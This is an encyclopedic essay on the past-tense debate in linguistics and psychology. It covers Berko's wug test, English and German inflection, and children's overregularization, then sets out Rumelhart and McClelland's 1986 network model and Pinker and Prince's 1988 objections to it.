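# Rules or Statistical Patterns? The Past-Tense Debate and Neural Networks, from 1986 to 2026

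## English past tenses, German plurals and the question about rules

The past-tense debate is a long-running dispute in linguistics and psychology about how people inflect words, or change their form to mark grammar, as in *walk/walked* or the German *Hund/Hunde* ("dog/dogs"). One side holds that speakers use a mental rule to make the regular forms and keep the exceptions in memory. The other holds that a single system of learned associations, much like an artificial neural network, makes both. The dispute took its present form in 1986, when *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, described such a network.

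Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) described an experiment in which she showed picture cards to children between four and seven and read them a few lines about each, leaving off the last word for them to supply. One card showed a man swinging an object. The children heard that he knew how to rick and had done the same thing yesterday, and 73 per cent completed "Yesterday he ..." with *ricked*. Another card showed a birdlike creature called a wug, and then two of them, and 91 per cent said *wugs*. Psychologists still call the procedure a wug test.

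The argument depends on the words being new. A child who gives *witches* as the plural of *witch* may have memorised it, but no child can have memorised *gutches*, the plural of Berko's invented *gutch*, because nobody had ever said it to them. Berko concluded that the children had rules for dealing with new words. Few people in the field would have objected. Thirty years later, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince described the belief that linguistic knowledge consists of rules and principles as the one thing researchers had agreed on until recently.

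Only 36 per cent of the children in Berko's study gave *gutches* as the plural of the invented word *gutch*, although 91 per cent could say *glasses*. The invented verbs *mot* and *bod* need an extra syllable in the past tense, and only 33 and 31 per cent of the children got them right, although 73 per cent got the real word *melted*. Most of the rest repeated the verb unchanged ("yesterday he bod"). Berko proposed that the children had a simpler rule than adults have. They added a *d* sound, which automatically becomes *t* after a sound like *k*, and they treated a verb that already ended in *t* or *d* as if it were already in the past tense. She counted these errors as evidence for rules because they were orderly.

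She also tested twelve adults, all college graduates. Asked for the past tense of *gling*, 75 per cent said *glang* or *glung*; for *bing*, half said *bang* or *bung*. Only one of 86 children said *bang*. The adults were copying a group of only about ten real verbs, such as *ring* and *cling*. A larger group of about nineteen verbs, such as *cut* and *bet*, does not change in the past tense, yet no adult left *mot* unchanged. Berko attributed this to consistency, since nearly every verb in *-ing* is irregular, whereas many verbs in *-t* are regular (*pat/patted*). So the experiment that seemed to prove a rule also showed people extending a pattern to a new word because it sounded like old ones, as an associative system does.

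### The English past tense

The regular English past-tense ending, spelled *-ed*, is pronounced in three ways, depending on the verb's last sound. After *t* or *d* it is /ɪd/, as in *melted*. After any other voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords, such as *p*, *k* or *sh*) it is /t/, as in *stopped*. After all other sounds it is /d/, as in *climbed* or *played*.

About 180 English verbs are irregular, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus in *Why do children say "breaked"?* (1996). They are a small part of the vocabulary, but many of them are common. Marcus says that 86 per cent of the thousand most common verbs are regular, and McClelland and Patterson, who are on the other side of the debate, give the same figure in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002). That leaves about 140 irregular verbs in the top thousand, which must be most of the irregular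 verbs in English.

Many of these verbs fall into families, which Pinker and Prince list in an appendix:

- *hit*, *cut*, *put* and *hurt* stay the same, and every verb in this family ends in *t* or *d*;
- *feed/fed*, *bleed/bled* and *meet/met* shorten the vowel;
- *sing/sang*, *ring/rang*, *drink/drank* and *swim/swam* go one way, while *cling/clung*, *sting/stung* and *swing/swung* go another;
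- *blow/blew*, *grow/grew*, *know/knew* and *throw/threw* share a vowel change of their own.

Verbs that sound alike do not always belong to the same family. *Drink* becomes *drank*, but *think* becomes *thought* and *blink* becomes *blinked*, so a short set of exceptionless rules cannot replace the list of irregular verbs. A bare list is also inadequate, because people sometimes extend an irregular pattern to a verb that does not take it. This error is called over-irregularization, and the usual example is *brang* for *brought*.

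### The German plural

English has one dominant way of making the past tense. German has five main ways of making a plural, or eight if one counts separately those that also change the vowel. This change, called umlaut, moves the vowel forward in the mouth (*u* to *ü*, *a* to *ä*).

| Ending | Without umlaut | With umlaut | Where it tends to occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Straße/Straßen (street) | – | most feminine nouns; most nouns ending in an unstressed *-e* |
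| -e | Hund/Hunde (dog) | Kuh/Kühe (cow) | often masculine or neuter nouns |
| none | Daumen/Daumen (thumb) | Mutter/Mütter (mother) | often masculine or neuter nouns |
| -er | Kind/Kinder (child) | Wald/Wälder (forest) | a small group of nouns |
| -s | Auto/Autos (car) | – | surnames, abbreviations, recent loanwords |

The right-hand column gives only tendencies. The feminine noun *Kuh* takes *-e*, for example, while *Mutter*, also feminine, takes no ending. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, describe the system as having statistical tendencies but no absolute rules. Even the most common ending, *-(e)n*, appears on just under half of all nouns. Meaning helps a little in predicting the ending, since nouns for male people and animals tend to take *-n*, as *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) notes.

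German plurals are still far from random. In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn gave a computer program 24,640 German nouns. The program predicted each plural by copying the pattern of the most similar-sounding noun, and it was right 72 per cent of the time without any information about gender or meaning. A German speaker who meets a new noun has several clues to its plural, but they may suggest different endings.

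### Frequency, productivity and defaults

A pattern's type frequency is the number of different words that take it, and its token frequency is how often those words occur in speech or text. In "she went out, went home and fed the dog", *went* counts as two tokens but one type. Irregular English verbs have a low type frequency because there are few of them, and a high token frequency because people use them very often. German nouns that add no ending in the plural show a milder form of this imbalance, making up 17 per cent of types and 29 per cent of tokens in the counts that McCurdy and colleagues use. Any theory in which people learn a pattern by meeting it often therefore has to specify which kind of frequency matters.

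A pattern is productive if speakers extend it to new words. The English plural *-s* is productive, since speakers form *wugs* from the made-up noun *wug*, but the *-en* of *oxen* is not. Berko suspected that *-en* might well be productive if English had even one other noun like *ox*, such as *box/boxen*, and no competing pairs like *fox/foxes*. Productivity comes in degrees. The adults she tested extended the pattern of *ring* and *cling* to new verbs, but only to ones that sounded very similar.

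"Default" is a stronger notion. A default is the ending speakers use when nothing in memory suggests another, whatever the word sounds like. The clearest cases are words that resemble an irregular one but still take the regular ending. McConville and Thompson (2012), in *Default vs. frequent; Other kinds of evidence*, collect English examples. Julia Child and her husband are "the Childs," and a proofreader may find three "man's" on page one. Speakers know the words *children* and *men* but don't use them here.

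The default past-tense ending in English, *-ed*, is also by far the most common, so it is hard to tell whether people say *ricked* because *-ed* is their fallback or because they have heard it on thousands of verbs. German seems to separate these explanations. Its plural ending *-s* is rare, at about one noun in twenty-five, yet it appears in just the places where English uses its default. For example, the family of the novelist Thomas Mann are *die Manns*, although the ordinary plural of *Mann* ("man") is *Männer*. German linguists have called *-s* the *Notpluralendung*, the emergency plural ending. If *-s* really is a default, frequency alone cannot explain why an ending becomes one. Researchers still dispute whether it is, which is why German plurals take up so much of the past-tense debate.

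### Children's errors

Children learning English sometimes say *goed*, *breaked* or *holded*. This is overregularization, the use of the regular ending on an irregular verb. Adults almost never do it, so children cannot be imitating their parents. In Berko's study, the experimenter misread a card showing a bell and told a boy that the bell *rang*. When asked what the bell did, the boy said that it *ringed*. The experimenter corrected him, but he replied that this was what he had said and then said *ringed* again.

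These errors became famous for their timing. Rumelhart and McClelland describe a first stage in which a child uses a handful of common past tenses, perhaps *came*, *got*, *gave*, *looked*, *needed*, *took* and *went*, and gets them right. Later the same child says *comed* or *camed*, and later still the correct forms replace these errors. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped development, because accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then rises again with age. The traditional reading was that the child first memorises single words, then discovers the rule and applies it too widely, and finally learns where it doesn't apply.

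The U is shallower than this account suggests. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker, Ullman and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5 per cent. They did confirm the left-hand side of the curve, in which a long run of correct forms comes before the first error. In *More overregularizations after all*, Maratsos objected that the low average hides substantial periods of error in three children recorded over time, one of whom, Abe, made far more errors than the others. He added that overall rates would be low for most children even if *goed* were, for a while, a real alternative in the child's grammar and not a slip. On either view, children don't simply replace *went* with *goed*. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves warned that the stages are not sharply separated, and that one child may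 use *came*, *comed* and *camed* in a single conversation.

Neither the errors nor the U-shape can settle whether there is a rule. Marcus, who believes there is one, concedes that overregularization does not prove it, because a network with no explicit rules can make the same errors. The U-shape can also appear in a system that has nothing to do with language. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a wavy curve in which one stretch sat 0.8 above the general pattern. Early in training, the network placed that stretch about 0.65 above the pattern, then slid back to 0.43 before recovering, although the mix of examples never changed. The slide was deepest when exceptions made up only 2.5 per cent of the examples, and it almost vanished at 40 per cent. One of the four curves Sabatelli tried produced no real slide, so the effect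 is not inevitable. Learning a curve is also very different from learning a vocabulary, but the experiment shows that a learner can get worse before getting better without having discovered a rule.

### Three accounts, and two meanings of "rule"

The dual-mechanism account, also called "words and rules", grew out of Pinker and Prince's work. In this account, a rule adds *-ed* to anything the mind has labelled a verb, while irregular forms are stored in an associative memory, where similar words support one another. If memory supplies a form such as *sang*, that form blocks the rule. Otherwise the rule applies, producing *ricked* or, in a child whose memory for *went* is still weak, *goed*.

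In the single-mechanism account, one network of weighted connections produces both *walked* and *sang*. The network adjusts slightly with every example and extends either pattern to new words to the extent that they resemble old ones. McClelland and Patterson add that a verb's sound and meaning should affect such a network even when the verb is regular, whereas they should not affect a rule that applies to all verbs.

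Albright and Hayes (2003) take a position between the two in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, arguing that speakers have many rules and learn them from the statistics of their vocabulary. Each rule has a confidence score that reflects how well it works on the words the speaker knows. A rule that changes *-ing* to *-ung* could then get a fairly high score from a few verbs. This would explain the answers Berko's adults gave, and speakers would not need a separate associative memory to produce *glung*.

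People use the word "rule" in two ways. A rule can describe what someone does, or it can be something in the mind that causes them to do it. Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate the difference with a honeycomb, an example they owe to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. One can state a rule for the regular shape of its cells, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule. They held that the past tense might be similar. Speakers would behave, at least roughly, as if they followed a rule, but no rule in their minds would cause the behavior.

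Both sides accept that "add *-ed*" describes most English verbs well, but they disagree about whether anything in the speaker's mind corresponds to it. Pinker and Prince pointed out that failing to find the rule inside a network does not settle the question, since the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems does not show any rules of logic either. It is easier to specify how a mental rule should behave. By Marcus's criterion, it applies equally to every member of a category, however little that member resembles the words the speaker already knows. His example is an invented verb, *ploamph*, that sounds like nothing in English. If speakers have the rule, they should form *ploamphed* as readily as *ricked*, whereas the verb's odd sound should make a difference if they have only associations.

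## 1986: Rumelhart and McClelland's network

Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that speakers know the rules of their language in some sense, but disputed an account of that knowledge they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view. According to this view, the mind stores each rule as a statement and uses it to speak, understand and judge sentences. Speakers cannot report the rules because only the language system can access them or use the code they are in. In this account, children learn a language by forming hypotheses about its rules and replacing those that don't fit what they hear. They are born with some knowledge of what human languages can be like, which limits the hypotheses they consider. Rumelhart and McClelland cited a 1984 book by Pinker as an example of a worked-out theory of this kind.

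Their alternative was the honeycomb idea, that a mechanism can produce orderly behavior without containing a rule that describes it. Their earlier model of how people recognise printed words worked this way. It had units for letters and words but none for spelling rules. People see letters more accurately in a string that follows English spelling than in a random one, and the model showed the same advantage. For both people and the model, the advantage was as large for SLNT, which is not a possible English spelling, as for SLET, although a strict spelling rule would treat the two strings differently.

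Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense because people often cited it as a clear example of children learning a rule. They wanted to build a network that had no rule but still went through the three stages they described in children (correct *came*, then *comed* and *camed*, then *came* again). They published the work in the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a pair of books about models in which many simple units work at the same time.

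### Coding a verb

The network receives the root of a verb, such as *come*, and produces a past tense. It has a fixed set of input units, each of which is either on or off. Pinker and Prince explain that a word is an ordered string of sounds, but a set of units has no order. To represent order, Rumelhart and McClelland coded each sound together with its neighbours, a method they borrowed from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. If # marks the edge of a word and A is the vowel of *bait*, then *came* becomes three triples, #kA, kAm and Am#, which they called Wickelphones. The order of the sounds is implicit in the set of triples. For example, *slit* and *silt* contain the same four sounds but have no triple in common.

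Thirty-five distinct sounds make 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 possible triples. A network with one input unit and one output unit for each triple would need about two billion connections. It also could not apply what it learned about kAm to the very similar gAm. So Rumelhart and McClelland broke each triple into features. Every sound gets one value on each of four scales, which cover roughly the type of sound, a subdivision of that type, the place in the mouth, and voicing or vowel length. The *k* of *came* is an interrupted consonant, a stop, back and voiceless. The *a* is a vowel, low, front and long. The *m* is an interrupted consonant, a nasal, front and voiced.

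Each unit in the network stands for a combination of three features, one from each sound in the triple. Rumelhart and McClelland called this combination a Wickelfeature. To save units, they kept only combinations whose two outer features come from the same scale. For kAm, the outer sounds give four pairs (interrupted and interrupted, stop and nasal, back and front, voiceless and voiced). Each pair combines with each of the vowel's four features, so the triple turns on 16 units. One of these units represents "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", and it also turns on for the middle of *bid* or *map*. What the network learns from *came* therefore partly carries over to similar-sounding words.

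The scheme has 460 units, 260 for triples inside a word and 200 for triples at its edges. *Came* turns on at most 48 of them. Rumelhart and McClelland then blurred the pattern because this made the network generalize faster. For each active unit, they also switched on about 90 per cent of the units that shared its middle feature and one of its outer features. The code was crude, and six pairs of sounds had identical descriptions. Rumelhart and McClelland claimed only that it was good enough for the 500 or so most frequent English verbs, and it became one of the main targets of criticism in 1988.

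### Firing, learning and decoding

A single layer of connections runs from each of the 460 input units to each of the 460 output units, which makes 211,600 connections with nothing in between. Each has a weight, which is zero at the start. To compute a past tense, the network adds up, for each output unit, the weights of its connections from the input units that are on. This sum is the unit's net input. The unit also has a threshold, θ, and the chance that it comes on is

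p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

When the net input equals the threshold, the chance that the unit turns on is one half. This chance approaches 1 as the net input rises above the threshold and 0 as the net input falls below it. T, the "temperature", sets how random the responses are. The randomness allows the same network to produce *came* on one occasion and *comed* on another. It also slows learning, so the regular verbs interfere with the irregular ones for longer.

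Learning uses the perceptron procedure, which Frank Rosenblatt had described in 1962:

1. The network receives a verb's root, and each output unit comes on or stays off.
2. The procedure compares each output unit with the correct past tense, coded in the same way.
3. If the unit is in the right state, nothing changes.
4. If it is off and should be on, each weight from an active input unit goes up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1.
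5. If it is on and should be off, each of those weights goes down by 1 and the threshold goes up by 1.

The procedure does not mark verbs as regular or irregular, and it does not search for a rule. It assumes that the learner already knows that *came* is the past tense of *come*. Pinker and Prince accepted this assumption as a reasonable simplification.

The output is a set of features, which may not match any word exactly. A separate "binding network", which does no learning, turns these features into sounds by making candidate words compete. It divides a fixed amount of support from each active feature among the candidates that contain it, giving stronger candidates a larger share. A candidate that accounts for many features on its own can therefore suppress a similar one. Each candidate ends up with a response strength between 0 and 1.

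For most of the results, the binding network had only four candidate past tenses per verb, such as *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved* for *give*. Rumelhart and McClelland let it assemble its own strings of sounds only in the final test. They estimated that doing so throughout the learning phase would have taken more than three years of computer time.

### The rule of 78

To show why such a network passes through three stages, Rumelhart and McClelland built one small enough to print in full, with eight input units and eight output units. Every input pattern switches on three units: one of 1, 2 and 3, one of 4, 5 and 6, and one of 7 and 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8 and 1-6-8 becomes 1-6-7. They called this the rule of 78. It covers 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 patterns. A network of this size can accurately store at most eight unrelated associations,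 but it learns all 18 of these easily because what it learns from one pattern helps with the others.

In the small network the thresholds stay at 0 and T is 15. If an output unit should be on and each of the three active inputs has a weight of 15 to it, its net input is 45. Since 45/15 = 3, the unit comes on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 95 per cent. A unit that should be off receives −45 and comes on about 5 per cent of the time. Each unit is therefore right about 95 per cent of the time, but all eight are right at once only about two-thirds of the time, since 0.95^8 is roughly 0.66.

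Then they added an exception, 1-4-7, which has to stay 1-4-7, much as *hit* stays *hit* in the past tense. In the first phase they trained the network on just this pattern and one regular pattern, 20 times each. In the second phase they trained it on all 18 patterns, 17 of them regular. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the weights they printed. For the exception, output unit 7 should be on and output unit 8 should be off.

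| Training so far | Net input to unit 7 | Chance it is on | Net input to unit 8 | Chance it is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns, 20 times each | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 92% | −11 − 11 − 11 = −33 | 10% |
| Then all 18 patterns, 10 times | 11 + 11 − 35 = −13 | 30% | −9 − 13 + 36 = 14 | 72% |
| All 18 patterns, 40 times | 20 + 22 − 50 = −8 | 37% | −19 − 18 + 54 = 17 | 76% |
| All 18 patterns, 500 times | 71 + 70 − 92 = 49 | 96% | −70 − 70 + 91 = −49 | 4% |

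The network gets the exception right at first, because with only two patterns to learn it makes no difference which of them is regular. After ten rounds of training on the full set, the weights from input 7 are −35 to output 7 and +36 to output 8, which is right for almost every pattern. For the exception, these weights outweigh the contributions of inputs 1 and 4, so the network usually produces 1-4-8, the equivalent of *goed*.

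Recovery is slow because weights change only after an error, and at this point the regular patterns still cause most of the errors. Once the network rarely gets these wrong, most corrections come from the exception, and the weights from inputs 1 and 4 grow until together they outweigh the one from input 7. Neither is enough alone. The regular pattern 1-5-7, for example, gives output 7 a net input of 71 − 28 − 92 = −49, so it still correctly becomes 1-5-8.

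No single part of the network stores the exception. The weights that produce 1-4-7 in the first row of the table are very different from those that produce it in the last row, and Rumelhart and McClelland thought this was why the network lost its early learning. The first set of weights worked only while the network had just one other pattern to handle.

### Training on 420 verbs

For the full simulation, Rumelhart and McClelland took 506 verbs from a frequency count of American English. The ten most frequent were eight irregular verbs, *come*, *get*, *give*, *take*, *go*, *have*, *make* and *feel*, and two regular ones, *look* and *live*. They trained the network on these ten verbs for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. The share of regular verbs therefore rose from 20 to 80 per cent between the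 tenth pass and the eleventh. They left the 86 least frequent verbs out of the training.

Rumelhart and McClelland meant the schedule to reflect a child's experience. Children hear all kinds of verbs from the start, but the two researchers assumed that a child can learn a verb's past tense only after mastering its present tense, and that a child's vocabulary grows very fast at some point. They admitted that their schedule exaggerated this jump. According to Seidenberg and Plaut's *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (2014), critics objected that the schedule did not reflect children's experience at all.

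During the first ten passes the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. The response strength of the correct irregular forms rose above 0.5, while that of the overregularized forms fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. On the eleventh pass, performance on the eight frequent irregular verbs dropped. From then until about the thirtieth pass, overregularized forms such as *comed* and *camed* had a higher combined strength than correct ones such as *came*. After that the correct forms were stronger again and kept gaining. By the end the network made almost no errors on its 420 verbs, although the frequent irregular verbs never quite caught up with the frequent regular ones, which showed no dip.

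The network's learning curve is U-shaped like children's, but deeper. For about twenty training passes, wrong forms were more likely than correct ones, whereas most of the children Marcus and colleagues later studied rarely made such errors.

### Errors on different types of verb

Preschoolers overregularize some types of irregular verb, giving them regular endings, more often than others. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had reported the rates for different types in 1982, using the spontaneous speech of 31 children. Rumelhart and McClelland compared these rates with a ratio from their network, the strength of the overregularized forms divided by the combined strength of the overregularized and correct forms.

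| Example | Children: overregularized | Network, passes 11–15 | Network, passes 11–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *blow/blew* | 80% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| *sing/sang* | 55% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| *bite/bit* | 34% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| *break/broke* | 32% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| *feel/felt* | 13% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *catch/caught* | 10% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

In passes 11 to 15 the order is close to the children's, with *blow/blew* at the top and *feel/felt* and *catch/caught* at the bottom. The differences are much smaller than in the children, though, and over the longer period the *sing/sang* group drops to last place. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that frequency was the cause, since verbs like *sing* are fairly rare in real speech but the network saw all its medium-frequency verbs equally often. They also conceded that it was unclear which passes corresponded to the age of the children, which makes the good match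 in the earliest period weaker evidence.

The network did lead to a new explanation for the order. Bybee and Slobin had proposed that *blew* is hard because it sounds so unlike *blow* that children may not realise the two belong together. This can't explain the network's difficulty, since it always received the two forms as a pair. Rumelhart and McClelland attributed the difficulty to the pattern of most English verbs, which keep the whole root and add a *t* or *d* sound. *Blow/blew* does neither, and the other verbs of its type depart from the pattern in different ways. *Feel/felt* changes its vowel but does end in *t*.

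The network also treated verbs ending in *t* or *d* differently from other verbs, as Berko's children had done with *mot* and *bod*. When Bybee and Slobin asked preschoolers for past tenses, the children added a regular ending to verbs without a final *t* or *d* 203 times and left them unchanged 34 times. For verbs ending in *t* or *d*, the counts were 42 and 157. The network showed the same reversal in passes 21 to 30. For verbs not ending in *t* or *d*, the regular form had a strength of 0.52 and the unchanged form 0.11. For verbs ending in *t* or *d*, the strengths were 0.32 and 0.41. In passes 11 to 15, however, the regular form was still stronger even for verbs ending in *t* or *d*.

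Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network's errors with those in Stan Kuczaj's 1977 study of children. Kuczaj had found that younger children mostly made errors like *goed*, which adds the ending to the root, and that errors like *wented*, which adds it to the past tense, became relatively more common with age. In the network, forms like *goed* were at first much stronger than forms like *wented*, but the two were about equal after 100 passes. The network also yielded an untested prediction. For verbs like *sing*, whose irregular change leaves the end of the verb alone, errors like *sanged* should replace errors like *singed*, but *slepted* should remain rare compared with *sleeped*.

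### The 86 unseen verbs

After training, Rumelhart and McClelland froze the weights and presented the 86 verbs they had held back. For each verb they counted how many of the 460 output units were in the right state, including those that were correctly off. The share of correct units was 92 per cent for regular verbs, 84 per cent for irregular verbs and 91 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

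This does not mean that the network produced nine past tenses out of ten correctly. Nine per cent of 460 units is about 41 wrong units per verb, and a few wrong units in the wrong places can turn one word into another. To find out what words the network would produce, they let the binding network assemble any string it could from triples that occurred in their verb list, and counted a response if its strength was at least 0.2. The results for the 72 unseen regular verbs depend on how strictly one counts:

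| Criterion | Regular verbs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The correct form is among the responses | 60 of 72 (83%) |
| The correct form is the strongest response | 55 of 72 (76%) |
| The correct form is the only response | 48 of 72 (67%) |

For six verbs, *jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail* and *glare*, no response reached a strength of 0.2. The network turned *slip* into *slept* and gave both *sepped* and *sipped* for *sip*, following the pattern of *sleep/slept*. It left *hug* unchanged. It added the ending twice to seven verbs, as in *dripted*, *stepted* and *typted*. Rumelhart and McClelland knew of no reports of this error but expected that people would occasionally make it, particularly with verbs ending in *p* or *k*. A few responses were unlike anything a speaker would say. *Mail* gave *membled* alongside *mailed*, and the strongest response for *tour* was *toureder*.

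The network produced the correct form at all for only 3 of the 14 unseen irregular verbs: *bid* (unchanged), *wept* and *clung*. It gave most of the others a regular ending, producing forms such as *catched* and *digged*. A child who had never heard *caught* or *dug* would probably make the same mistakes. The network had never seen *cling*, so it must have produced *clung* by extending the pattern of verbs like *swing*. Whenever it gave an unseen verb a regular ending with a strength above 0.2, it chose the right one of the three pronunciations for the verb's final sound.

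Rumelhart and McClelland defended these results by noting that Berko's children gave regular past tenses to her invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time, so the network's record was not obviously worse. But the children's usual error on verbs like *mot* was to repeat the verb, whereas some of the network's errors were forms like *membled*. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that extra connections among the output units would prevent such responses, but they had not had time to try it. Later networks have a quite different design. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, call the 1986 model "severely outmoded" and argue that most of the objections to it do not apply to modern networks.

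### What they concluded about rules

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that one can explain how children learn the past tense while treating rules only as descriptions of the language. In their account, a child does not need to discover the rules, or even that there are any. Nor does the child have to decide whether a verb is regular, or whether to store or derive its past tense, because "a uniform procedure" produces every form, familiar or new. According to Seidenberg and Plaut, this was surprising at the time because the task seemed to require two mechanisms. A rule could produce *baked* but not *took*, and a memorised list could supply both but not the past tense of a new verb.

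Rumelhart and McClelland considered describing the whole network as a single large rule that derives every past tense, or as a memorised list that produces new forms by analogy, but found neither description quite right. In their account, the network stores associations on top of one another in the same connections, so similar verbs reinforce each other and blend. If the roots of English verbs had nothing in common, the network would not generalise and would never produce *goed*.

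Rumelhart and McClelland were more cautious about rules in general. Some people had concluded from their earlier work on word recognition that linguists could do without rules, but Rumelhart and McClelland declined to go that far. They thought that rules describe what people say and accept fairly closely, and that such descriptions are even more useful for sentences than for word recognition. They claimed that networks of this kind may be sufficient to produce lawful behavior, so that nobody has to assume a stored rule to explain it. Such a model can remove an argument for mental rules without showing that children have none.

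## 1988: Pinker and Prince's objections and the dual-mechanism alternative

Rumelhart and McClelland based their case on how well their network matched English and the way children learn it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince checked both in a 121-page article. They called the model a tour de force because it made exact predictions that nobody could adjust afterwards to fit the facts, which they thought almost unheard of in research on child language. But they concluded that it was wrong about English and about children, and that it gave no reason to stop explaining language with rules.

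### What a network could mean for rules

Suppose that a network did match English speakers. Pinker and Prince described three possible consequences for rules, using "connectionism" for the study of the mind through networks of simple units:

- In implementational connectionism, networks are the machinery that runs the rules. One network might find a word in memory and pass it to another that attaches an ending, so that each step of the rule corresponds to something in the machinery.
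- In eliminative connectionism, nothing in the network corresponds to a rule or to the steps of applying one. The rule is only a rough summary of what the network does.
- In revisionist connectionism, the network does work with symbols, but not the ones linguists have proposed. Linguists would have to change their rules but not give them up.

Pinker and Prince targeted the eliminative conclusions that Rumelhart and McClelland drew. The network itself seemed to them mostly revisionist, because its design implies an unusual theory of English. In this theory, a word is an unordered set of three-part features, and forming a past tense means replacing some of these features with others. Many of Pinker and Prince's objections test this theory as a linguist would test any other.

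They also rejected the idea that a rule is real only if the mind stores it as a statement and reads it. A network will always copy its input if each input unit has a connection of strength 1 to the matching output unit and of strength 0 to the others. The rule "copy the input" describes this network exactly, even though no part of the network reads a rule.

### Problems with the triples

The network's code of overlapping triples gives some different words the same representation. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". *Albal* consists of the triples #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. *Albalbal* consists of the same five, three of which occur twice. A unit is either on or off, so the code doesn't record how often a triple occurs, and the two words are represented identically. This caused no problem in 1986, because the code distinguished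 all the English verbs in the sample, but it rules out the triples as a general account of how people represent words.

The code is also a poor measure of similarity. *Slit* and *silt* share no triple, so they come out as different as *slit* and *horse*. Yet sounds often swap places this way as a language develops. English *bird* was once *brid*, *third* was *thrid* and *horse* was *hross*. Breaking the triples into features helps a little, because *l* and *i* are both voiced, but turning *brid* into *bird* still takes as many replacements as turning it into *blud*.

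The network can easily learn some changes that no language uses. For example, it could learn to reverse words, turning *pit* into *tip* and *brag* into *garb*, as easily as it could learn to copy them. Copying requires a strong connection from each input unit to the output unit for the same three features, and reversal requires an equally strong connection to the output unit for those features in the opposite order. All the weights start at zero, so neither task starts closer to its solution. Pinker and Prince presumed that languages lack reversal because people cannot represent it mentally. They inferred this from the world's languages, not from an experiment on learners.

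Copying therefore has no special status in the network, although nearly every English past tense contains a copy of the verb. To get from *kill* to *killed*, the network has to learn, feature by feature, to replace the piece il# with the pieces ild and ld#. A rule that adds an ending to the verb keeps the verb intact automatically. Many languages also form words by repeating a whole stem, as if English made *dum-dum* from *dum*. The network could memorise examples of this, but it could not learn a general rule for repeating stems, because nothing in it represents "the stem" independently of particular sounds.

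### One pattern, many endings

Rumelhart and McClelland counted their network's correct choices among the pronunciations /t/, /d/ and /ɪd/ as a success. Pinker and Prince pointed out that this choice is not specific to the past tense. It also appears in participles (*was kicked*, *was slugged*, *was patted*) and in adjectives made from nouns (*hooked*, *long-nosed*, *one-handed*). A parallel choice appears in plurals (*hawks*, *dogs*, *hoses*), present-tense verbs (*hits*, *sheds*, *chooses*) and possessives (*Pat's*, *Fred's*, *George's*). Even words without an ending fit the pattern. *Act* ends in two voiceless consonants, and no English word ends in a mixture such as /gs/ or /kz/.

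In a rule-based account, a child learns that the past-tense ending is /d/ and separately learns two general facts about English pronunciation. Neighbouring consonants at the end of a word agree in voicing, and a vowel separates consonants that are too similar. A network that handles only the past tense has to learn the whole pattern from past tenses, and other networks would have to learn it again for plurals, possessives and the rest. By Pinker and Prince's count, networks would learn the pattern about eleven times, and it would be a coincidence that all the results agreed.

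### Words that sound the same

*Ring* and *wring* sound identical, but their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*. The past tense of *lie* is *lied* when it means to tell an untruth and *lay* when it means to recline, and in many dialects people *hanged* a murderer but *hung* a picture. A network whose only input is sound must produce the same past tense for both verbs in each pair. In Pinker and Prince's view, a past tense belongs to a particular word, and sound is just one of that word's properties.

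Verbs made from nouns are more revealing. A baseball player who hits a ball that a fielder catches in the air has *flied out*, although birds *flew*. Soldiers *ringed* a city, not *rang* it. Pinker and Prince, who credit the observation to the journalist H. L. Mencken and an explanation to the linguist Paul Kiparsky, argued that irregularity is a property of verb roots. *Fly out* comes from the noun *fly*, meaning a high ball, and nouns have no past tense, so the verb takes the regular *-ed*.

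Pinker and Prince argued against the obvious repair of giving the network each verb's meaning as well as its sound, because meaning is a bad guide to the past tense. *Hit*, *strike* and *slap* have similar meanings but form their past tenses differently (*hit*, *struck*, *slapped*), while *stand* and *understand* have different meanings but follow the same pattern. A network with access to every aspect of meaning could also learn distinctions that no language makes, such as one past-tense ending for verbs about man-made objects and another for the rest.

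### New verbs

For 24 of the 72 unseen regular verbs, the network did not give the correct past tense as its only answer, and for six of these it gave no answer. Pinker and Prince judged 14 of the other 18 to be unlike the mistakes people make, among them *squakt* for *squatted* and *maded* for *mated*. Together with the six missing answers, that made 20 serious failures, or 28 per cent of the 72 verbs. Pinker and Prince noticed that the failed verbs tended to resemble one another, as *jump* resembles *pump* and *soak* resembles *smoke*, and suggested that the network had not been trained on enough verbs with the right features. A speaker who knows the rule can form the past tense of a new verb without having met similar ones.

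Pinker and Prince rejected the defence that Berko's children did little better, arguing that such experiments underestimate what children know. They added that children grow into adults, and every adult can produce the past tense of *soak*. They compared a theory that explains only errors to a model of a car engine that imitates failing to start on cold mornings by doing nothing.

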